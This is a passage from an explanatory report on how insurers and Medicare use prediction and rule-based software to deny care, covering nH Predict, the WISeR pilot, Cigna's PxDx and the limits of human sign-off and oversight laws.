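When the median is used as a limit, half the patients need more time than it allows, even if the tool predicts the median perfectly. For people like Walter, the median really is 15 days. More data would help only up to a point. If the tool also recorded diabetes, which slows healing, it could sort the ten patients into two more uniform groups, but half of each group would still need longer than that group's median.

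A prediction made on admission also goes out of date. If Walter still can't walk to the bathroom on day 15, he is not one of the five who recovered sooner. The other five needed 16, 19, 24, 33 and 53 days. Their median is 24, so the same ten records now support an estimate of 24 days instead of 15.

The database may have a further problem because it records how long patients stayed, which can be shorter than they needed. Suppose an insurer uses the mean of 20 days as its limit, and ten more patients arrive with the same needs as the first ten. Nobody now stays beyond day 20, so the mean recorded stay falls to 15. If the insurer then lowers its limit to 15, the mean falls again, to 13. These shorter stays would look like faster recovery. No public information shows whether naviHealth trained its tool on stays that insurers had cut short, or corrected for them if it did.

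A facility could still use the 15-day estimate to plan, for example by ordering Walter's walking frame in good time and having a nurse reassess him on day 14. What happened next would depend on his condition. CMS took this view in its February 2024 guidance to Medicare Advantage insurers, which said that they could use software to predict a length of stay but could not end payment because of the prediction alone. The insurer has to look at the patient's condition.

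### The Lokken lawsuit

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction as a limit. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and that the family spent about $150,000 on his care in the year before he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing in federal court in Minnesota on behalf of everyone in the same position.

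The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or fired those who departed from the prediction. If that target applied to an employee's whole caseload, someone with 20 patients predicted to stay 15 days each could exceed the 300-day total by only three days. One patient who needed ten extra days would put the employee over the target unless others left early. The plaintiffs also say that patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before payment denials began, and that employees refused to show them the tool's reports because the information was proprietary.

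UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell facilities and families what care a patient may need, and says that doctors serving as medical directors decide on refusals using Medicare's criteria. This account and some of the plaintiffs' allegations could both be true, because a doctor could sign every refusal while the predicted date determines which patients' files reach the doctor, and when.

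In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its review process. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because a change in policy or in the mix of patients could also have raised the rate. The lawsuit doesn't include a test of the predictions either, since its alleged 90% error rate comes from refusals that were later reversed on appeal.

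In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the court can compare what the company promised with what it did, without ruling on Medicare's standards. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

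In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records. The most useful records would show, for each patient, the predicted date, the date payment stopped and the doctor's reasons. If payments stopped on the predicted date far more often than patients' recoveries could explain, that would be strong evidence that employees treated the prediction as a limit.

### How WISeR reviews a request

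WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, is a pilot that requires approval before treatment for selected services in six states. Traditional Medicare had rarely required such approval. The pilot is due to run for six years. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists one contractor for each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington.

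CMS chose services that it considers open to fraud or overuse and that patients can usually wait for. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) lists epidural steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, among others. CMS later postponed two services, which left 13 for the first year.

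A doctor sends the request and supporting records to the contractor, directly or through Medicare's regional claims contractor. Software may approve the request without anyone reading it. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The contractor should answer within 72 hours.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor can formally appeal only after providing the treatment anyway, billing Medicare and having the claim denied. Before providing the treatment, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before anyone outside the process will review the case.

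CMS describes the process as optional because a doctor may skip the request and just bill, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The doctor typically has 45 days to send records, and the review can take weeks or months. Few practices will want to wait that long to learn whether Medicare will pay for an expensive implant.

### What a refusal earns

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent. Let s be the contractor's share, A the average past payment for that kind of claim in the region, and d the proportion of such claims that Medicare was already denying as unnecessary. For each refusal that stands, the contractor earns:

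s × A × (1 − d)

Sources differ on the contractor's share, s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, put it at up to 20% in March 2026. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%. If the share is 20% and the past denial rate is 3%, the contractor earns $194 for denying a $1,000 treatment and nothing for approving it.

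CMS built in several protections. The contractor gets only one payment for the same patient, service and provider within 120 days, so it earns no more by refusing a request three times than by refusing it once. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the contractor's payment for up to a year to see whether the refusal stands. If the doctor treats the patient and wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back from the contractor.

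But the contractor earns the same $194 whether the doctor agrees that the treatment was pointless or still thinks the patient needs it but has no time to resubmit the file. It also bears none of the harm to the patient, much like the bank that counted only its own handling costs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS says that quality scores counter this incentive. The scores are based partly on the accuracy and speed of a contractor's decisions. Records that EFF obtained show that a low score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%. A contractor paid $194 for each of 1,000 lasting refusals would lose $19,400 from a 10% cut, and could make up the loss with about 111 more refusals. CMS can also demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a contractor from the pilot. These are much stronger threats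 if CMS checks enough decisions to know when to use them.

### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more.

The records show that the contractors missed the 72-hour target for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The number of patients was probably smaller, because a doctor may have sent the same request several times. Virtix refused more requests than it approved. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, another article from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts the approval rate in Washington at 47% up to March 30. Medicare Advantage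 insurers approve about 92% of requests, but those requests cover a much broader range of care, so a lower rate for services that CMS picked as doubtful isn't surprising in itself.

In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested the rest. CMS would not postpone the start, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This fail-open default is expensive for Innovaccer, which earns nothing from approvals, and it is some evidence that contractors don't always refuse as much as they can. By April, the company still hadn't finished some features.

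A policy of approving every request does not help much if the approvals don't arrive. In March, medical practices in Ohio complained about long waits and poor communication. One said it had waited more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision, and that patients' surgeries had to be cancelled in the meantime.

The most detailed figures on delays come from Washington. Senator Maria Cantwell, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published a survey of 16 hospitals by the state hospital association. Procedures that patients used to get within about two weeks were taking four to eight. In the University of Washington's system, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. (Cantwell's table compares those 15 to 20 days with approval times of one and three days "pre-WISeR". Traditional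 Medicare had no such approval step for most of these services, and one and three days are the pilot's own targets for urgent and routine requests.)

One of Cantwell's cases is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. His doctor recommended an injection in February. Virtix refused the request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the doctor first applied. In the meantime Edgerly couldn't drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the clinic would not provide it while the dispute continued. After the injection he could walk again.

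Refusing one part of a treatment can also stop the rest. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who was waiting for a procedure to relieve pressure on his spinal nerves. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) lists that procedure as one of the two that CMS had postponed. But the pilot refused another component of his treatment plan, and Magnuson said this effectively blocked the whole plan.

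### CMS's defence

CMS argues that these treatments can be harmful. An unnecessary operation carries the same surgical risks as a necessary one. The agency also says that it has not changed what Medicare covers, and that the pilot excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS center in charge of the pilot, told KFF Health News that the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care" (*Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, carried by CBS News).

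CMS can also cite an earlier program that required prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips. An evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, although some patients had been refused. Contractors in that program did not earn a share of the savings, so it is better evidence for prior authorization in general than for WISeR's way of paying contractors.

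The fraud argument is strongest for skin substitutes. KFF found that Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mainly because the average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. They made up 83% of spending on the services that CMS chose for WISeR. But only 9% of the patients who used those services received skin substitutes, while 86% received orthopedic pain treatment. Spending on the other services rose by less than 7% in five years, so most of the patients who now face delays are seeking care that contributed little to the surge in spending. CMS also cut the price of skin substitutes nationwide in January 2026 and expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%, with or without prior authorization.

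Nearly everyone who has supplied evidence has something at stake. The contractors earn money from refusals, while hospitals and pain clinics earn it from the procedures. Cantwell voted to end the pilot in July 2026, when the Senate declined, 46 to 50, to take up the proposal. EFF chose which documents to highlight while still in litigation with CMS. The status reports are harder to dismiss because they came from Medicare's own claims contractors as the problems were happening. CMS also acted on some of the complaints. In the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or corrective action plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

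### What anyone knows about the software

The published records cover the waiting times well but contain little about the software. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy or bias, and says it remains unclear what data the contractors used to train their systems. No published study compares the software's recommendations with those of independent doctors reading the same files.

Much of the trouble in Washington had more ordinary causes. Only the employee who submitted a request could see its progress in Virtix's portal, so a request could stall while that person was on holiday. CMS required a corrective action plan from Virtix because the company was too slow. The law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that CMS's findings did not concern the accuracy of Virtix's AI. A low approval rate could come from a badly trained model,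 missing records, an unclear form or reviewers who read the criteria strictly.

Approval rates from the Texas pilot are easily mistaken for a measure of how well the software performs. Healthcare Dive reports EFF's statement, taken from the Washington Post, that contractors there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes this as humans approving requests that the AI had denied. On that reading, people reversed 22 of every 38 refusals by the software, which would be a terrible record.

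But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere, the Texas contractor, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". If so, the software approved 62 easy requests out of 100 and passed the other 38 to clinicians, who approved 22. CMS designed the process to work this way. The same newsletter describes the 62% as requests approved on the doctor's first try, so some of the 22 may have succeeded only after the doctor sent more records. To tell these possibilities apart, one would need the log of each request, showing what the software recommended, what the clinician decided and which documents arrived in between.

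### Fewer treatments

The pilot has reduced the number of treatments. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch, using records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 49,000 clinics. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that from January to June, spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5%, relative to the other states. There were about 110 fewer visits a month for injections and 56 fewer for the other services. If these are averages per state, the sample had about 6,000 fewer visits over the six months.

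The researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need approval, so a general decline in care is an unlikely explanation. But the count doesn't distinguish treatments that were refused from those that were delayed or that doctors stopped offering because of the paperwork. Some of the missing visits may have been delayed until July.

Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Experts disagree about spinal injections. In 2025 a guideline panel in the medical journal BMJ advised against them for chronic back pain, but many pain specialists still use them, and patients such as Edgerly report dramatic relief. The study's funder, Arnold Ventures, has an interest in health spending policy, and one of the two authors disclosed ties to the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, though neither fact would easily explain a fall of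 this size.

### When a correct refusal still harms the patient

Few of the published cases clearly involve harm from a decision that followed the rules. Edgerly's contractor eventually approved the same injection, so he probably met the criteria all along. If his first request lacked a document, the refusal was correct based on the file, even though he met the criteria; if nothing was missing, the reviewer made a mistake. It is unclear from the accounts of his case what changed between March 4 and March 30.

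A clearer example is Irene, an invented patient whose injections cut her pain by 60% for ten weeks. Medicare's regional criteria generally allow another injection only if the last one gave at least 50% relief for at least three months. Irene's doctor records the ten weeks accurately, and the reviewer refuses. Nobody has made a mistake, and Irene can't climb her stairs. (The same criterion may explain an odd request to Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer in the CBS News story. He was already making a 2½-hour drive for each quarterly injection when his clinic asked him to come in once more just to record how he felt. If he doesn't go, a reviewer may lack proof that the last injection worked.)

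Medicare could stop covering Walter's facility stay after 24 days because he no longer needs daily nursing or therapy. He lives alone and still can't wash or cook without help, but Medicare doesn't pay for a facility stay when a patient needs only that kind of help. If he fell in the shower a week after going home, even a perfect prediction of his recovery would not have prevented it.

To show that a refusal like Irene's followed the rules, an investigator would need the criterion in force that day and the file the reviewer had. An independent clinician who doesn't know the original decision should then reach the same answer from the complete medical record. If the clinician would have approved the care, the fault lay in the review or in documents missing from the reviewer's file.

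Showing that the refusal harmed her is harder, because her pain might have eased or persisted whatever Medicare did. One method is to compare patients just on either side of the limit, such as those who got eleven weeks of relief and those who got thirteen. The two groups should be much alike, except that Medicare pays for another injection for only one of them. If the patients without it end up taking more opioids or having more surgery, the three-month rule is probably hurting some of them. The rule's purpose would still matter. Refusing Irene was an accident if CMS wants to stop injections that don't work, but it may be what CMS intended if the goal is to limit how much steroid a patient receives.

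CMS plans to monitor some of these outcomes, including new prescriptions for pain medication, surgery, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. It will learn much more if it separates patients whose refusals an independent reviewer would uphold from those whose requests should have been approved.

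## Whether a human sign-off catches the error

A doctor who checks Irene's refusal against Medicare's criteria will uphold it, because the criteria require three months of relief and her file shows ten weeks. Payers still present such checks as a main safeguard. WISeR's contractors must have a clinician review every refusal, and UnitedHealth says its doctors, not its software, decide on refusals. A sign-off can catch a software fault or a misread file, but the reviewer needs more than signing authority to catch harm caused by following the rules.

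### What a reviewer needs

Suppose Ruth's office requires a caseworker, Amir, to approve every stopped allowance. The software shows that she has been away for nine weeks and that the limit is eight. Amir handles 200 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, so he has 135 seconds for hers, which is enough to check the dates but not to phone anyone. Extra time wouldn't help if he could only reread the record, which doesn't mention the hospital. If he phoned Ruth and learned where she was, he would still need the authority to keep paying her. He would be unlikely to use it if his manager ranks staff by cases closed, or investigates payments wrongly made but never payments wrongly stopped.

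So Amir needs time, facts beyond the file, authority to depart from the rule, and no penalty for doing so. If any one of these is missing, the check fails. Suppose caseworkers have enough time in 80% of cases like Ruth's. Half of those with time find the missing fact, half of those who find it have the power to act on it, and half of those with the power use it. They would then rescue 10% of the people the rule was not meant to reach. Giving every caseworker enough time would raise that to only 12.5%.

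HMRC's temporary staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand, but the payroll records that might have changed their minds came later in the process.

### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches

Cigna, a large US health insurer, has for more than a decade used a system of fixed rules called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each of about 50 low-cost tests and treatments, Cigna lists the diagnoses that it thinks justify the procedure. The doctor's bill includes a code for the diagnosis and a code for the procedure. If the two codes match the list, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to approve the denial.

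ProPublica, investigating with The Capitol Forum in 2023, described that last step from internal records and interviews with former employees. The medical directors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for those two months.

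Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, said Cigna wanted it because an ordinary denial, which passed through a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of these tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, which was less than reviewing each file the old way would have cost.

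One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

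The second doctor evidently spent longer than 1.2 seconds, since the letter mentioned the patient's history. But his objection would apply to anyone's first diagnosis. The outside reviewer considered what the test was for and what it had found, and comparing two codes cannot show either.

Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The scorecards don't prove that Cigna penalized slow reviewers, but a doctor who opened every file would have stood out.

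### Cigna's reply

In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for speeding up payments to doctors. On a page responding to the investigation, Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. That is consistent with ProPublica's count, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of 5 million claims. But no doctor needed to see the 94%, so the figure doesn't measure how carefully doctors reviewed the rest.

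The company's better argument is that the harm is small. PxDx checks bills after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting a test. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the claim, and doctors in Cigna's network should not pass an unpaid bill on to the patient. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients that fund the plans. H in the cost rule is usually small here, though van Terheyden still received a $350 bill.

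Cigna also compares PxDx to Medicare's checks. This is partly fair, because Medicare's checks can also deny a claim without a reviewer when the diagnosis and procedure don't match. But Cigna's letters carried a doctor's signature, and the members who later sued say their plans promised a medical director's decision.

In its formal answer to that lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". (Software that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one with no machine learning.) In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with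 the claim before approving a denial.

Even by that account, the doctors had little more information than the software. A medical director who spent ten minutes on those items could confirm that the codes didn't match, but could not learn why van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test.

### The case against Cigna

Cigna members sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because none of them had received the letter Cigna sends after a PxDx denial. The other three could continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members, and two of them could also continue with a claim under California law.

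The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) addresses what counts as a human decision. Cigna had argued that its doctors made the decisions because they approved the denials. Judge Drozd held that Cigna could not read its plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a competent, licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and he wrote that, as alleged, a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. He made no finding about how long the doctors really took, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

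The case was still in its evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one more plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, which left two, only one of whom has a claim under California law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. It proposed an October 29, 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other members, with arguments on that question running until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case in Connecticut is using the same witnesses.

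Those documents may show how often a medical director declined to sign. A rate near zero would fit the plaintiffs' account but would not prove it, because software that only compares codes will rarely get the comparison wrong. A record of which files the doctors opened would be more useful.

### What happens when people review advice

Even reviewers with enough time tend to accept a computer's advice too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditing that summarizes this research, distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss problems the software did not flag. The main danger for someone signing denials is following bad advice.

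A 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi tested whether doctors catch errors in a language model's advice. The 44 participants, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI, each diagnosed six written cases and were free to ignore the model. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult accurate advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The doctors with accurate advice scored 85% on average and the others 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

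Experience offers some protection against accepting a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and the most experienced readers both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. These radiologists had the full image in front of them and could disagree without being punished. Meeting the four needs therefore makes a good review possible but doesn't guarantee one.

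*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined a task closer to claims work. A default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit, is much like a procedural denial. Reviewers checked whether creditors' papers met requirements such as proof of who owned the debt. Reviewers with AI help were at least as accurate as those without it on all seven requirements measured. The largest gain was in checking the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued too late. Unassisted reviewers were right 78% of the time on this requirement, and assisted reviewers did about ten percentage points better. When the AI was wrong, though, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than unassisted ones.

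The type of task may explain some of these differences. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but reduce this overreliance when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can quickly find a payment date on a page, but deciding whether Walter can manage at home takes much more work.

A reviewer who looks for evidence may still look for the wrong kind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, participants who researched a question online became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The paper also reanalyzes earlier experiments with more encouraging results and concludes that the human judges probably did well because they had knowledge the model lacked.

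### When reviewers did help

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had that kind of extra knowledge. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a worker uses a risk score from a statistical model to help decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied those calls in 2020 and found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could search the county's records, which gave them other reasons to doubt a wrong score.

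A 2022 study of the same county, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The workers clearly did more than approve the score, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better.

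Michigan's unemployment agency provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Its fraud findings were wrong about half as often when staff took some part as when the process was fully automated. But staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and many of the findings they took part in were still wrong.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the software's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. At an insurer, a doctor would read the request and the medical record, write down a decision and only then see what the software had recommended. This takes longer than signing a batch and would remove most of the savings from a system like PxDx.

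### Green's case against oversight rules

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies assume that people can, which makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. An agency facing doubts about its software can promise that an official will approve every decision. If the system then harms people, the agency can blame the official.

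Some of his evidence comes from his own experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019. The participants, 554 online workers rather than judges, assessed criminal defendants before trial, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the score alone. They were also poor at telling how accurate the score or their own predictions were.

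Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Under his approach, Cigna could not count a doctor's signature as a safeguard unless it had tested whether the signing doctors noticed bad denials. If it put 100 bad denials into the batches and the doctors stopped five, the company would have to find another safeguard.

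Critics of this position can point to Allegheny County, where workers did catch errors even though no one had designed a test for it. They can also reply that the failures come from badly designed jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight an organizational design problem first and an interface problem second, and the legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed institutional rules to make overseers more reliable. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price add that a person in the process can serve purposes besides correcting errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity or slowing the process down.

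These replies are good reasons to keep reviewers, but they don't answer Green's complaint about what agencies use reviewers to justify. Dignity is a poor defense of PxDx, since a doctor who never opens a patient's file does little for that patient's dignity. The evidence also supports Green's demand for testing, because the benefit of review varies so much between settings that nobody could predict it just from knowing that a doctor approves every denial.

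Green's argument mostly concerns faulty algorithms. Harm that follows from correctly applied rules adds a difficulty that better-designed jobs would not remove. The experiments above measure whether people notice a wrong answer, but Irene's refusal is correct under the criteria, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer would uphold the refusal unless the reviewer had the power to make exceptions.

### What American laws require

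Laws on human review usually specify who must decide and sometimes what that person must consider, but they give much less detail about the conditions in which the person works.

| Law | Time to review | Facts beyond the file | Power to depart from the rule | Protection from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | No minimum | Medical history, doctor's recommendation and notes | Only where Medicare's criteria leave room | Not addressed |
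| California SB 1120 | No minimum | Clinical history and individual circumstances | Clinical judgment about necessity | Not addressed |
| GDPR Article 22 | No minimum | The person may give their view | Guidance expects power to change the decision | Not addressed |
| EU AI Act | No minimum | Depends on the system and the employer | Power to override the software | Only a general duty of support |

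Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial. The rule protects Walter from a cutoff based on a prediction alone. It would help Irene less, because the insurer has to follow Medicare's coverage criteria. If those require three months of relief, her circumstances matter only where the criteria allow.

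California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and other software that health insurers use to review medical necessity. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. Because the law covers "other software tools" and reviews after treatment, Cigna could not avoid it by arguing that PxDx is not an algorithm. A review of two codes and a coverage policy would be hard to reconcile with the law's requirements.

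Other states passed similar laws in 2025. Texas barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make even part of a decision to refuse care. Arizona required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The Arizona wording comes closest to giving the reviewer authority, but a doctor whose employer counts completed cases may have trouble using that authority.

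State insurance laws also don't cover most Americans who get insurance through a job. Their employers fund the plans themselves, and federal law prevents states from regulating such plans as insurance. That federal law does require a plan to follow its own terms, which is why the promise that a medical director would decide mattered so much in the Cigna case.

American rules set deadlines for insurers to answer. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but an insurer can meet them by giving each doctor more files and less time for each.

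### What European laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

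The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by adding an employee who approved whatever the computer recommended. To prevent this, European data protection authorities issued guidance calling for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold the bank her score.

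That reasoning could apply to an insurer that buys a predicted discharge date from another company and nearly always follows it. It is less certain how far it applies to a flag that an organization produces for its own staff. In the UK, HMRC says that its Child Benefit checks involved no automated decisions. Under a 2025 law, the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". An official who approves a travel match with no means of checking it may not be meaningfully involved.

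The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A machine-learning tool that decided whether to stop Ruth's allowance would count as high-risk. It is less clear whether a tool that only selects applications for checking, like the Dutch childcare model, would too.

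For health insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims, so a private insurer's software for refusing a hospital bill could fall outside it. Banks' fraud screens largely fall outside it too, because the list does not name them and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act also isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so PxDx, Michigan's MiDAS and Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI.

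An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. From that date, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The organization using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A regulator could read "support" as including enough time, although the Act sets no minimum time.

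*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that these overseers are supposed to protect people's fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. In its example of a hiring system, the overseer must consider EU discrimination law and can't just accept the maker's statistical definition of fairness. This makes it harder to tell whether automation bias influenced a decision, because people may disagree about what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

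The power to override the software helps Amir when it miscounts the weeks Ruth was away. If the count is right, he can disregard the recommendation, but the statute still ends her allowance after eight weeks.

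## What appeals correct and what they miss

An appeal lets a claimant add facts that the first reviewer lacked, and sometimes puts the case before someone who doesn't work for the payer. But most people whose claims are denied don't file one.

### Five levels for a Medicare Advantage patient

Imagine that Walter's plan had refused to authorize his move from the hospital to the nursing facility in the first place. The government's guide for patients, *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, sets out five levels of appeal. For care that a patient hasn't yet received, the 2026 limits are:

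| Level | Who decides | Limits on filing | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan | 65 days | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 30 days |
| 2 | An independent review entity | None, because the plan forwards the case | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 30 days |
| 3 | A judge or attorney at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | 60 days, and at least $200 at stake | No statutory limit |
| 4 | The Medicare Appeals Council | 60 days | No statutory limit |
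| 5 | A federal district court | 60 days, and at least $1,960 at stake | Up to the court |

Walter's doctor can file the first appeal for him, and the plan must give it to a doctor who had no part in the refusal. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* explains that if the plan still refuses, it must send the file to the independent review entity, an outside company that CMS hires. The case also goes there automatically if the plan misses its deadline, according to HHS, the US health department.

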